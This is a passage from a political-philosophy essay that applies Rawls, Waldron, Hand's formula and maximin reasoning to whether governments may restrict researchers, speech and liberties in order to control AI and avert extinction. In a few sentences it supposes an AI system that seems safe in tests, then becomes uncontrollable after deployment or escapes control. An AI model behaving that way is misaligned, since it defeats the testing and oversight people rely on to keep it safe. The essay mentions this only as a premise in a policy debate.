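| Group | Share of population | Liberty before | Liberty after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
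| Majority | 95% | 100 | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Minority | 5% | 100 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | | 100 | 97 | 10 | 6.7 |

The trade looks good if we consider only the averages, a 3% loss of liberty and a one-third fall in risk, but the minority loses 60% of its liberty and its risk doubles. Its risk rises because officers may kill innocent members of a group they suspect. In 2005, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician they had mistaken for a terrorist. Waldron cites his death to show that security measures can take away some people's safety as well as their liberty.

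An airport search that lowered everyone's liberty to 97 would reduce average liberty by as much as the detentions do, so someone who looks only at averages has no reason to prefer the search. Rawls has a reason to prefer it, because the minority in the table could not accept having less liberty on the grounds that this makes their own freedom more secure.

Almost every law burdens some people more than others. A new highway ruins the restaurants on the old road, and we don't usually call that an injustice. Waldron replies that people have a right not to be detained without trial, but restaurants have no right to their customers. Rights are supposed to limit what a society may demand of a few people for everyone else's benefit.

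Who bears the burden also depends on how accurately officials identify dangerous people. Zedner (2014), in *Terrorizing Criminal Law*, reports that in the decade or so after 2001, British authorities arrested 1,963 people for terrorism offenses, of whom 246 were convicted of terrorism-related offenses. Some of the others may have been dangerous, and arrest requires less evidence than conviction, but many innocent people probably bore part of the burden of keeping everyone else safe.

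### Is there a real trade-off?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2007) defend weighing liberty against security in *Terror in the Balance*. They argue that governments should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency and that courts should not second-guess them. They imagine a frontier of policies that give as much security as possible for a given amount of liberty. A government below the frontier can improve both, but once it reaches the frontier, it can increase one only by reducing the other. When an attack makes people value security more, a rational government will move along the frontier and give up some liberty.

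According to Christianity Today's review of *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule argue that governments are better than courts at finding the right balance between liberty and security in an emergency, but do not defend particular measures taken after 2001. Their claim is plausible where speed and secret information matter. A judge would probably be worse than a specialist agency at deciding whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon.

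Posner and Vermeule also think that advanced democracies rarely overlook a chance to increase security without reducing liberty, or to increase liberty without reducing security. Macdonald (2009) disagrees in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and officials inspected about 5% of them. Inspecting more would have cost money but restricted liberty very little.

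Macdonald's other main example concerns liberty. After 2001, Britain allowed the government to detain foreigners indefinitely without trial if it suspected them of terrorism, while British suspects stayed free. In 2004 the country's highest court ruled against this power by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted the government's claim of an emergency, although several had doubts. But they could not see why the government needed to detain foreigners if it could manage without detaining British citizens who posed a similar threat. The case suggests that courts can defer to a government about how serious a danger is and still ask why one group has to bear the burden.

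Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that examples like these do not refute the thesis, because it allows that some policies are below the frontier. He is right, since a government that cannot always find a way to improve both liberty and security will eventually have to choose between them. But this version of the thesis claims much less. We cannot use it to determine whether a particular government has reached the frontier, and a frontier drawn in totals would not distinguish the detentions in the table, which fall on a few people, from airport searches that impose the same total loss of liberty across many. A defender could give extra weight to losses that fall on a few people, but would then need a theory of justice to decide how much.

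Secrecy creates a further problem for deference. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance?*, imagines a government that imposes a curfew, saying that a neighboring country is about to invade. Citizens ask for the evidence, and the government replies that publishing it would expose its spies. Citizens who suspect that officials have exaggerated the threat must rely on those same officials to decide what to release. A government with a secret AI project could similarly cite dangerous test results that nobody outside could check.

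### Does security come first?

Meisels agrees with Waldron that balance is the wrong image, but for a different reason. In classical social contract theory, people set up a state for their safety. She takes personal safety to be a prerequisite of liberty, so the two cannot be weighed against each other. She thinks we should ask what contract people would make about liberty and security in different circumstances. If the threat grew, they might agree to a readjustment.

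This defense has a built-in limit, because a contract has to give each party a reason to sign. The minority in the table would have less liberty and less safety, so a theory that begins with safety gives them no reason to agree. Even Thomas Hobbes, who thought people should submit to a sovereign for security, took safety to mean more than bare survival. Waldron quotes Hobbes's remark that it includes "a happy life so far as that is possible".

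Weighing may even protect liberty better than a strict ranking that puts safety first. Sagar reports the historian Richard Tuck's argument that if people treat rights as absolute and two of them conflict, the right to life will usually take priority and civil liberties will give way. A utilitarian can treat security as one interest among several, and may decide that a way of life is worth some danger. Tuck's argument applies to theories that give life priority over everything else, so it does not directly affect Rawls. It would be a problem for someone who defended concentrated control by appeal to a basic right to survive.

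A milder criticism of the image is that security measures sometimes increase liberty. *Against A Crude Balance* (Wittes 2011) calls the relationship a "hostile symbiosis", in which liberty and security depend on each other but can also threaten each other. Wittes observes that even people who reject the balance metaphor tend to fall back on it. They like to quote Benjamin Franklin's line that those who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety deserve neither. But Franklin wrote it in 1755 to defend both self-government and security, during a dispute over whether Pennsylvania's elected assembly could tax the colony's ruling family to pay for defense.

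Wittes thinks some surveillance supports liberty in this way. Cameras in a subway may let people travel at night who would otherwise stay at home. Similarly, if officials monitored the largest AI training runs, they might be able to leave alone researchers who use smaller computers. This does not answer the distributive objection, because one person may feel free to travel while the guards keep stopping another.

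Neocleous (2007) makes the most radical criticism in *Security, Liberty and the Myth of Balance*, arguing that liberalism's central value has always been security and that talk of balance hides this. Liberals who accept the idea of balance will therefore keep making concessions, because they have already agreed that security is a good reason to limit liberty. In an earlier essay, *Against security* (2000), he notes that people often call a problem a security issue to make it seem more urgent, and that this usually leads to demands for more security. AI companies and officials who describe AI as a matter of national security may have the same effect, whether or not they intend it.

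Neocleous is probably right that the label affects which measures people will accept. But a virus designed with AI would kill people whatever we called the problem, and someone would still have to decide whether to restrict the model that helped design it.

### Who would bear the burden of controlling AI?

Controls on AI are easier to defend than most anti-terrorism measures in one respect. Extinction would kill everyone, including the people under restriction, so a researcher whom the government barred from publishing would share in the added safety. The trade is therefore partly between the researcher's own liberty and their own safety, as with a seatbelt. The burdens would still be very unequal, and some controls would serve purposes other than preventing extinction.

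Researchers would lose the most, since a ban could end their careers and officials might watch where they worked and traveled. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal secrets. Such a restriction protects a country's position in a race, but it doesn't make the researchers themselves safer unless they would be worse off if their country lost.

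Foreign nationals also cannot vote against the government that restricts them. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including some in "critical fields", although President Trump softened the policy within weeks. The British judges' question applies here too. If spies can bribe or extort an American engineer, the government needs checks on Americans as well, and those checks might be enough for everyone. Defenders of the restrictions can reply that the Chinese government has more leverage over people with relatives in China. That is a reason to look at each person's circumstances, but it doesn't justify excluding everyone with the same passport.

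Users of open models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to classify. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and critics warned that it could criminalize downloading a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most users would lose a convenient tool, not a basic liberty. But American companies that sell access to their own models would gain customers, so a legislature should be suspicious when those companies say that open models are too dangerous.

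People in countries without major AI projects might lose their say over decisions that affect them. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 allies and partners nearly free access to advanced American chips and capped sales to most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Limits on chip exports show how one government can decide how much computing power billions of foreigners may have, though they do not restrict a basic liberty.

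Even when it protects against extinction, concentrated control could leave some groups worse off. Suppose it lowers everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe from 10% to 4%. But it also creates a 2% chance of permanent oppression for citizens of the country in charge, whose leaders still have some reason to please them, and an 8% chance for everyone else. The total risk falls to 6% for the citizens and rises to 12% for the others. If only the citizens do this calculation, they will favor control.

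### What is left of weighing?

In a passage Zedner quotes, Waldron says the real balance is between the interests of an individual or minority and those of the community as a whole, rather than between liberty and security as two things everyone likes. He doesn't rule out readjusting civil liberties, but he thinks a government has to justify any change through principles about rights and fairness, and that wanting to be safer is not enough.

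Ordinary weighing is still appropriate where people bear similar burdens and share the benefits, or where no basic right is at stake. A legislature can compare the cost of testing AI models with the number of accidents it expects the tests to prevent. It can also weigh two restrictions against each other when both are fair to the people who bear them.

If a measure takes a basic liberty from a particular group, the government has to be able to explain it to that group. The government would need evidence that the measure works, and a reason it could not spread the burden more evenly or restrict fewer people. On Rawls's view, it would also have to show that the measure makes the group's own freedom more secure. If the evidence is secret, someone the group has reason to trust should be able to examine it.

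Compensation can help with some of these burdens. Sagar describes a proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman to make states pay innocent people they detain during an emergency. A government could likewise pay researchers their salaries while it kept them out of their field, which would be cheap if only a few hundred people were affected. Money would help less for citizens of a country with no seat on the council governing AI, because it would not give them a vote on the council's decisions.

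## When may a free society restrict people it regards as dangerous?

Governments have often restricted religious minorities, socialists and communists on the grounds that they were dangerous. Supporters of concentrated control would restrict some AI researchers for the same reason. Rawls discusses when this reason is good enough, mainly for restricting religion in *A Theory of Justice* and for restricting political speech in his lecture on the basic liberties. He sets a high standard in the book and a higher one in the lecture.

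### Evidence that everyone can accept

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls lets a government limit liberty of conscience to protect public order, because disorder endangers everyone's liberty. The government must reasonably expect damage to public order if it doesn't act, and it must base this expectation on evidence and ways of reasoning that everyone can accept, such as ordinary observation and uncontroversial scientific methods. The damage must be "reasonably certain or imminent". Possible damage is not enough, and in some cases neither is probable damage.

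This standard follows from equal liberty. If officials could act on evidence that only some citizens recognize, those citizens' views would count for more than everyone else's. Rawls compares Thomas Aquinas with Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Aquinas defended executing heretics because he thought corrupting the faith was worse than counterfeiting money, which was already a capital crime. But nobody can check by observation whether heresy harms souls. Rousseau would not tolerate religions that taught that outsiders were damned, because he thought people could not live in peace with neighbors they believed were damned. He was wrong, but his claim could be tested against experience.

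Some claims about AI meet this standard better than others. If people with no training in biology use an AI model to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, other laboratories can repeat the test. An estimate that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone depends much more on the forecaster's judgment, because it concerns systems that nobody has built. Forecasters give reasons and change their minds, so the estimate isn't an article of faith. But if a government restricted a basic liberty because of one expert's estimate when other experts disagreed, it would be favoring some citizens' judgment over others'.

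A company might try to exploit the standard by paying researchers to dispute any result it disliked. This might not work, because Rawls requires the methods to be uncontroversial, not the conclusions.

He also writes "or" rather than "and", so a distant danger can justify a restriction if it is reasonably certain. An asteroid that astronomers had tracked for years might qualify. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years is neither reasonably certain nor imminent.

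### Tolerating the intolerant

Rawls then considers a religious sect that would suppress other religions if it had the power. He thinks the sect would have no right to complain if others refused to tolerate it, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. But other citizens could still object on grounds of justice. The tolerant may restrict the sect only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and that of free institutions are in danger. This condition rules out restrictions imposed on a pretext or in a panic.

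Rawls bases this permission on a right of self-preservation, saying that justice does not require people to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence. Defenders of strict control over AI could quote this. But he adds that even here a society may not suppress some people's liberties simply to make greater liberty possible for others. The break-even calculation for concentrated control compares only total risks to liberty, so a measure could pass it and still violate this condition.

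Rawls expects most intolerant sects to become more tolerant over time, because people who benefit from a just constitution tend to grow loyal to it. Medina doubts this in *Militant Intolerant People* (2010), because he thinks life on the fringe of society may make extremists more radical. Rawls makes an exception for a sect that is very strong from the start, or that grows too fast for loyalty to develop. He calls this a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve. AI may present a similar dilemma if it advances faster than laws and institutions can adapt.

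### Dangerous speech in the Supreme Court

In his lecture on the basic liberties, Rawls considers subversive advocacy, which means arguing that people should use force or break the law to bring about political change. He thinks a constitution should protect it because revolutionaries give reasons for what they advocate. A socialist who calls for a revolution is usually also arguing that the economy is unjust, so a government that silences the call also suppresses that argument. Rawls also sees such advocacy as a warning that many people have serious grievances. He develops this view through a series of United States Supreme Court cases.

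In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a socialist who had sent leaflets against the draft to men the army had called up. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government may punish words that create "a clear and present danger" of a harm Congress has a right to prevent. A week later Holmes relied on this ruling to uphold a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times. Debs had told a crowd that the ruling class had declared the war for its own purposes, but he had not called for violence.

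Rawls objects that Holmes asked how dangerous the speech was and ignored its role in a democracy. *On "Clear and Present Danger"* makes a related criticism. Holmes believed that the best test of an idea was whether it could win acceptance in open competition, yet his rule lets the government step in just when an idea begins to win.

Justice Louis Brandeis improved the rule in *Whitney v. California* (1927), a case about a woman who had helped organize a communist party. He argued that a danger justifies restricting speech only if it is so close that there is no time for full discussion. If there is time, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence."

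In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of eleven leaders of the American Communist Party. A jury had found that they conspired to advocate the violent overthrow of the government and intended to attempt it as soon as circumstances allowed. An encyclopedia article, *Dennis v. United States*, notes that prosecutors had offered no evidence of a present danger of revolution. This was a problem for Learned Hand, the appeals court judge who had heard the case earlier. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, he asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait. He answered that courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction needed to avoid the danger. The Supreme Court's leading opinion adopted this formula, and the Court upheld the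 convictions.

The Court changed direction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Rawls thinks this rule is much better than what came before.

### Hand's formula when the evil is extinction

Let *P* be the probability of a harm, *L* its size and *B* the damage that a restriction would do. Hand's formula justifies the restriction when *P* × *L* is greater than *B*. For ordinary harms this seems sensible, because a small chance of a riot would not justify sending someone to prison for years. But if the harm is the death of all 8 billion people, *L* is so large that *P* hardly matters:

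| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

Suppose officials think a speech against AI regulation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, because it might persuade a few legislators to reject an important safety law. The expected loss is 8,000 lives. A ten-year sentence like the one Debs received would ruin one person's life, so the formula easily justifies it, and arguably would even if the chance were one in a billion.

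Restricting a whole country does more harm. If Americans thought that a year of censorship was as bad as losing a week of life, censoring 330 million people for a year would be about as bad as losing 84,000 lives of 75 years each. A one-in-a-million risk would not justify this, but a one-in-ten-thousand risk would, since it represents 800,000 expected deaths. The formula therefore justifies almost any restriction on a few people and many restrictions on everyone.

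A defender of the formula can reply that *P* should be the amount by which the restriction reduces the risk, and that censorship can also increase the risk, because officials who silence critics may miss a warning. If that raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, censorship also causes 8,000 expected deaths. The reply is correct, but the result then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can measure either. The officials who want the restriction would probably supply the estimates.

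The judges in *Dennis* did not estimate a probability. In the leading opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He considered even an attempt that was certain to fail a sufficient evil for Congress to prevent, and he rejected probability of success as the criterion. He relied instead on the party's discipline, world tensions and uprisings in other countries.

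Rawls objects to the formula whatever numbers go into it. He says it reads like a maxim of decision theory for a government that wants to maximize the net sum of social advantages. This treats free speech as one advantage among many, which the priority of liberty is meant to prevent. The formula also gives no special weight to whether a danger is imminent, even though citizens can use free speech to deal with a danger themselves when they have time.

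Some lawyers reject Hand's formula for more practical reasons. Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, argues that the Supreme Court has required a threat to reach a minimum probability before it counts. He thinks this corrects for two biases. The government knows more about a threat than the people it wants to silence, and judges, like most people, overestimate unlikely dangers that arouse strong emotions. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, illustrates the second bias with Americans who gave up flying and bought gas masks after September 11.

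Requiring a minimum probability of harm would rule out restrictions based on one-in-a-million risks, but it would do less to restrain an official who thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was one in ten. People might well underestimate a danger they have never experienced, so it isn't clear that a rule meant to correct for exaggerated fears suits AI.

*Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?* suggests that the best reason for the imminence requirement is that the speech it protects has done little harm in practice. It says this was probably true in the United States from 1960 to 2001 but is more doubtful now, partly because of terrorist recruitment. Even a good record is weaker evidence about extinction, since a society that was wrong about it once would not survive to record the mistake.

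### A constitutional crisis

Rawls concedes that Brandeis's requirement of imminence may look irrational in many situations and "sometimes even suicidal". He thinks Brandeis was too vague about the kind of danger that could justify suppression. Brandeis had mentioned protecting the state from destruction or serious injury, whether political, economic or moral.

Rawls replaces this with what he calls a constitutional crisis of the requisite kind, in which free political institutions cannot operate effectively or take the steps needed to preserve themselves. An emergency does not qualify merely because it threatens to destroy the state. War is not enough, and neither is an official's assurance that the danger is grave and the government's measures are working. Suppressing political speech partly suspends democracy, so a government may do it only when there is no other way to save democratic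 institutions and the other basic liberties.

Rawls's main example is the American Civil War. The country held elections in 1862 and 1864 while hundreds of thousands of soldiers were dying. In August 1864 President Lincoln privately expected to lose to an opponent whose party wanted to stop the fighting. Rawls agrees that holding elections was dangerous, but he argues that there was no crisis of the required kind because the institutions could still operate. He concludes that if there was no such crisis then, there has never been one in American history.

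The Civil War example supports Rawls's claim about elections better than his claim about speech. As Medina notes, Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. In 1863 the army arrested Clement Vallandigham, a former congressman, for a speech against the war. Rawls would say such measures were unnecessary, and he may be right, but the Union did restrict free speech while it fought and won the war.

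Another of Rawls's examples is closer to AI. A democracy in a military rivalry with an autocratic power decides that nuclear weapons are inhumane and begins to give them up, hoping that its rival will follow. Rawls says this could be highly dangerous, but that the danger does not affect whether citizens may discuss the policy freely or whether the government must carry it out once they have properly chosen it. The same reasoning would protect people who campaign to slow AI down despite a foreign rival, and people who campaign to speed it up. However, a country that votes for reckless AI development also endangers people abroad who have no vote. They have a serious complaint against the policy, but that is not an obvious reason to ban debate about it.

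Medina thinks Rawls is inconsistent because *Brandenburg* lets a state punish incitement to imminent violence in ordinary times, while Rawls seems in his lecture to forbid any restriction without a constitutional crisis. The two positions are consistent if incitement falls outside the protected range of political speech. A government could then punish incitement at any time, and only the suppression of protected speech would require a crisis. This is probably what Rawls meant, since he uses *Brandenburg* to draw the line between protected and unprotected speech.

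### Dangers that give no late warning

Medina's more serious objection is that waiting for a constitutional crisis could be suicidal. He cites Germany's Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic, where extremists used political freedom to help destroy it. He also quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1949 warning that the Supreme Court might turn the Bill of Rights "into a suicide pact". Germany's postwar constitution allows it to ban parties that threaten the democratic order, and the country has remained a democracy.

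Weimar Germany is a mixed example because the authorities did restrict extremists. Several states banned Adolf Hitler from speaking in public in the 1920s, and in 1932 the national government briefly banned his party's stormtroopers. In 1933 Hitler's government used emergency powers to suspend freedom of speech and of the press. Earlier and firmer action might have stopped him, but the legal power to restrict dangerous people also helped him suspend these freedoms for everyone.

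The objection is stronger for AI than for extremist parties. Political movements usually grow visibly over years, but an AI system might seem safe in tests and become uncontrollable soon after deployment. By the time free institutions could no longer operate, there might be nobody left to restore them. Collins (2017) argues that free speech always involves real risks and that a risk-free version would be a formula for suppression. But citizens who accept some risk of riots or terrorism have not also accepted a risk of extinction.

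Defenders of early action can appeal to the definition of a crisis, which covers institutions that cannot "take the steps required to preserve themselves" as well as those that have stopped operating. If a catastrophe were three months away and no legislature or agency could respond in time, there might already be a crisis even though the legislature was still meeting. Whether existing institutions are that slow is a factual question. Rawls expects a good constitution to include democratic procedures for emergencies, so defenders would have to show that those procedures could not work either, not just that officials found them inconvenient.

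Rawls admits that he gives no systematic account of the difference between a constitutional crisis and an emergency, and says only that we can recognize it in a number of historical cases. But he thinks none of the cases he discusses was a crisis, so they mostly show what falls short of one. He says very little about what would count, beyond suggesting that a people might be overwhelmed from outside. He did not consider whether AI could overwhelm a country in this way, so anyone who believes or denies that it could is extending his account.

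### Where the analogy with AI fails

The danger from AI may come from the product itself, whatever its developers believe. Most AI developers are not revolutionaries and do not want to abolish anyone's liberty, so the argument about intolerant sects does not apply to them directly. A new model is also not usually a sign of grievances that a government ought to hear.

Subversive speech does harm by persuading people, and other speakers can try to persuade them otherwise. This weakens the charge that it is suicidal to require imminent danger before restricting speech. But argument cannot stop a virus or an AI system that has escaped control, so the special protection of political speech does not extend to every training run, and a government need not wait for a constitutional crisis to close an unsafe data center.

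Weighing costs against risks is also more appropriate for products than for people, because requiring safety tests costs a company money but doesn't restrict a basic liberty. Judge Learned Hand used a similar formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss it would prevent. *Against the Odds* (Helmreich and Pritchard) describes this as the standard legal test of negligence. When the possible loss is extinction, the formula can still justify very expensive precautions. If a government values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth up to $80 billion.

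The speech cases apply more directly to people who argue about AI. *Brandenburg* protects a writer who says that citizens would be justified in destroying data centers or that AI ought to replace humanity, but not a speaker who urges an angry crowd outside a data center to burn it down that night. Published research is harder to classify because a paper can both contribute to public debate and help someone build a dangerous system.

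## What would people choose behind a veil of ignorance if extinction were possible?

When Rawls limits the suppression of dangerous speech, he assumes that citizens have already agreed to put liberty first. Someone who doubts that liberty should still come first when extinction is possible can return to the original position and ask whether the parties would make the same agreement if they knew a technology might kill everyone. Rawls compares their caution to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Extinction seems to be the worst possible outcome, so maximin may seem to support concentrated control.

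### When maximin makes sense

*A Theory of Justice* illustrates the maximin rule with a choice among three decisions. Depending on circumstances, one could gain $1,400 or lose $800, and another could gain $1,200 or lose $700. The third gains between $500 and $800 whatever happens, so a person following maximin chooses it.

Rawls admits that this is an unusual rule. Most people would multiply each gain or loss by its probability and choose the decision with the highest expected gain. Maximin ignores probabilities, and he thinks that three conditions make this reasonable:

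1. The person cannot know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
2. The person cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes the person could hardly accept.

The conditions work best together, and Rawls thinks the original position meets all three to a high degree. The veil of ignorance hides the probabilities. His two principles guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum, which includes the basic liberties, and the parties do not want to risk that minimum for more wealth. Other principles might lead to institutions the parties would find intolerable. Utilitarianism, for example, might allow serious violations of liberty for greater social benefits.

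Rawls also describes a case in which maximin fails. Suppose one option pays either nothing or *n* dollars, and another pays either 1/*n* dollars or one dollar. If *n* is 1,000, a person following maximin gives up a chance of $1,000 to guarantee a tenth of a cent. Rawls accepts that this choice becomes irrational as *n* grows, but he replies that societies do not face such choices when designing their main institutions, because the real possibilities are much more limited. The reply is less convincing for AI, which might bring enormous gains along with some chance of losing everything.

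Rawls later distinguished the maximin rule for making decisions from his principle that inequalities must benefit the worst-off, which economists also call maximin. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls 1974) calls them "two very different things" and defends the principle without relying on the rule. Someone can therefore reject the rule and still accept Rawls's view of economic justice.

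### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational even in the original position. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the worst outcome of that is dying in a plane crash, which is worse than having a poor job. Maximin therefore requires the New Yorker to stay, however safe the flight and however good the job, and by the same reasoning it would forbid anyone from ever crossing a street.

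Harsanyi argues that people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. They may say they have no probabilities in mind, but he thinks their choices imply some. For example, someone who chooses to receive $100 if a candidate wins an election, rather than $100 if the candidate loses, is treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half.

He would have people in the original position assume they have an equal chance of being anyone in society. They would then choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility, which is also the one with the highest average utility.

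Harsanyi's rule avoids the absurdity about the plane, but it gives liberty much less protection. Suppose a government bans 5,000 AI researchers from their field and each loses half of their well-being. In a country of 330 million people, average well-being falls by less than a thousandth of one percent. If death means losing all of one's well-being, the ban raises the average if it reduces everyone's chance of dying by more than about 1 in 130,000. A larger restriction would need a larger benefit, but no liberty would be off limits. Defenders of concentrated control may therefore have a stronger case under Harsanyi's rule than under maximin, if they have good evidence that control would work.

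### Precaution against catastrophe

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's three conditions in 2006 to defend a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that a society should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes his main example. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice. Gardiner concludes that when all three conditions hold, a society should act to avoid the worst outcome. He thought climate change was a good case because its harms are uncertain and possibly catastrophic, while the cost of stabilizing emissions is manageable.

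Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. According to Hopster, this is the only point on which all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree. The requirement stops people from demanding protection against any disaster they can imagine, but it also brings probability back in because, as Sunstein notes, we cannot call an outcome unrealistic without some judgment of how likely it is. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) expresses doubt that any single principle captures our intuitions about caution, and suggests that the varied precautions people take in navigation capture them better.

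Sunstein is more sympathetic to maximin than Harsanyi was. He uses the term Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, for situations in which we can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He thinks economists who say that everyone's choices reveal probabilities miss the point. We could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, but that would not make the probabilities reliable. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

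But he thinks complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often give a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%, even if they cannot say which figure is right. He worries more about what a society would give up to avoid the worst case. A society that eliminated every possible AI disaster would lose extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. If it faced 20 possible catastrophes, it might spend so much on preventing one that it had nothing left for the others, or for dangers that were less terrible but 90% likely.

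Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. In *Maximin* (2020), he concludes that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being. In 2024 he still thinks it makes most sense when avoiding the worst case means giving up fairly little. He also says strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information would be imprudent, even if we end up taking too many precautions.

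People can give extra weight to bad outcomes without going as far as maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to do so. One is ambiguity aversion, which means assuming the worst when we have no sharp probabilities. The other is risk avoidance, which means paying more attention to the worse outcomes themselves. A simple form of risk avoidance is to square the probability that things go well. A 90% chance of survival then counts as 81%, so we treat a 10% chance of extinction as if it were 19%. A 1% chance of extinction counts as about 2%, so squaring roughly doubles the weight of a small risk, whereas maximin treats the risk as a certainty.

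Sunstein cites experiments in which the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked people to choose a principle for distributing income. Most wanted the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum for everyone, which suggests that people would choose neither Rawls's principle nor Harsanyi's. The result supports the idea that people want a guaranteed minimum, but it does not show whether they would want that minimum to include survival or liberty.

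### Free institutions or concentrated control?

Suppose the parties must choose between free institutions and concentrated control. They fear two disasters, extinction and permanent tyranny. Under maximin, their choice depends on how they rank these disasters and on which of them each option can rule out.

| Assumptions | Worst case under free institutions | Worst case under control | Maximin favors |
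|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is worse, and control may fail to prevent it | Extinction | Extinction | Neither |
| Extinction is worse, and control rules it out | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Control |
| The disasters are equally bad, and control rules out extinction | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Neither |
| Tyranny is worse, and only control can lead to it | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Free institutions |
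| Tyranny is worse, and either option can lead to it | Permanent tyranny | Permanent tyranny | Neither |

The first row is probably the most realistic. A council could make a mistake about an AI system, and even a perfect AI policy would leave the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If control can still end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer it, even if it would cut the risk of extinction from one in ten to one in a million.

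The parties could break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes. If both options can also lead to permanent tyranny, the options tie again, and the parties have to compare what happens when things go well. A free society that survives is better than one that survives after years of control, so the tie-breaker favors free institutions. This gives only weak support for liberty, because the rule still doesn't account for how much the controls would reduce the danger.

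In the second row, maximin favors control however small the probability of extinction. The parties would have to accept control to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, even if control made permanent tyranny almost certain, because they prefer tyranny to extinction and the rule doesn't take probabilities into account.

Gardiner's restriction to realistic threats helps a little. Suppose the parties ignore any risk below 1 in 1,000. If control reduces the risk of extinction from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000, it counts as ruling extinction out, and maximin favors it. If it reduces the risk only to 1 in 900, maximin favors neither option. It is hard to believe that a society's freedom should depend on such a small difference, or on exactly where someone sets the threshold.

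The last three rows depend on how bad permanent tyranny would be. Most people would rather live under an ordinary dictatorship than die, and they can hope that it will fall. If AI allowed a dictatorship to last forever and torture its subjects, many might think extinction was better. The parties do not know whether they represent a ruler's friend or a prisoner, and under maximin they would have to judge the dictatorship from the prisoner's position.

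Rawls's three conditions also raise doubts about using maximin here. The first and third may hold, because the probabilities of both disasters are very uncertain and both would be intolerable. But choosing control does not secure a minimum if control can lead to permanent tyranny. Whether the second condition holds, that people care little about what they give up, depends on the measure. If a government limits the size of AI training runs, people mainly give up money and faster progress. The parties might accept this loss, although it could be grave for someone waiting for a new medicine. If a government suspends elections and restricts speech, people give up basic liberties, which Rawls's parties refuse to risk for other gains. His conditions therefore support strict rules for AI companies better than they support concentrated control.

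### Principles or emergency measures?

A follower of Rawls can object that this exercise misuses the original position. The parties choose lasting principles for a society's main institutions, not specific measures such as closing a laboratory or postponing an election.

Rawls replied similarly to Harsanyi's examples about doctors and patients, saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi found this astonishing. He argued that a choice between two patients could easily be turned into a national policy for hundreds of thousands, and asked how many people a decision would have to affect before different moral principles applied. Concentrated control of AI would affect everyone, so it surely counts as macro.

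The objection is stronger if it concerns knowledge and permanence rather than size. In Rawls's theory, people apply the principles in later stages, when they write a constitution and pass laws knowing more about their own society. Legislators considering whether to suspend elections can examine test results and ask experts how long the danger will last. They know more about the probabilities than the parties behind the veil do, so they have less reason to use maximin.

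The parties would have good reason to reject a standing principle that a government may suspend basic liberties whenever extinction is possible. Some danger of extinction always exists, so the principle would let every generation's government suspend these liberties at any time, and the parties do not know whether the people they represent will have honest rulers.

### Porter and Gibbons's case against requiring democracy

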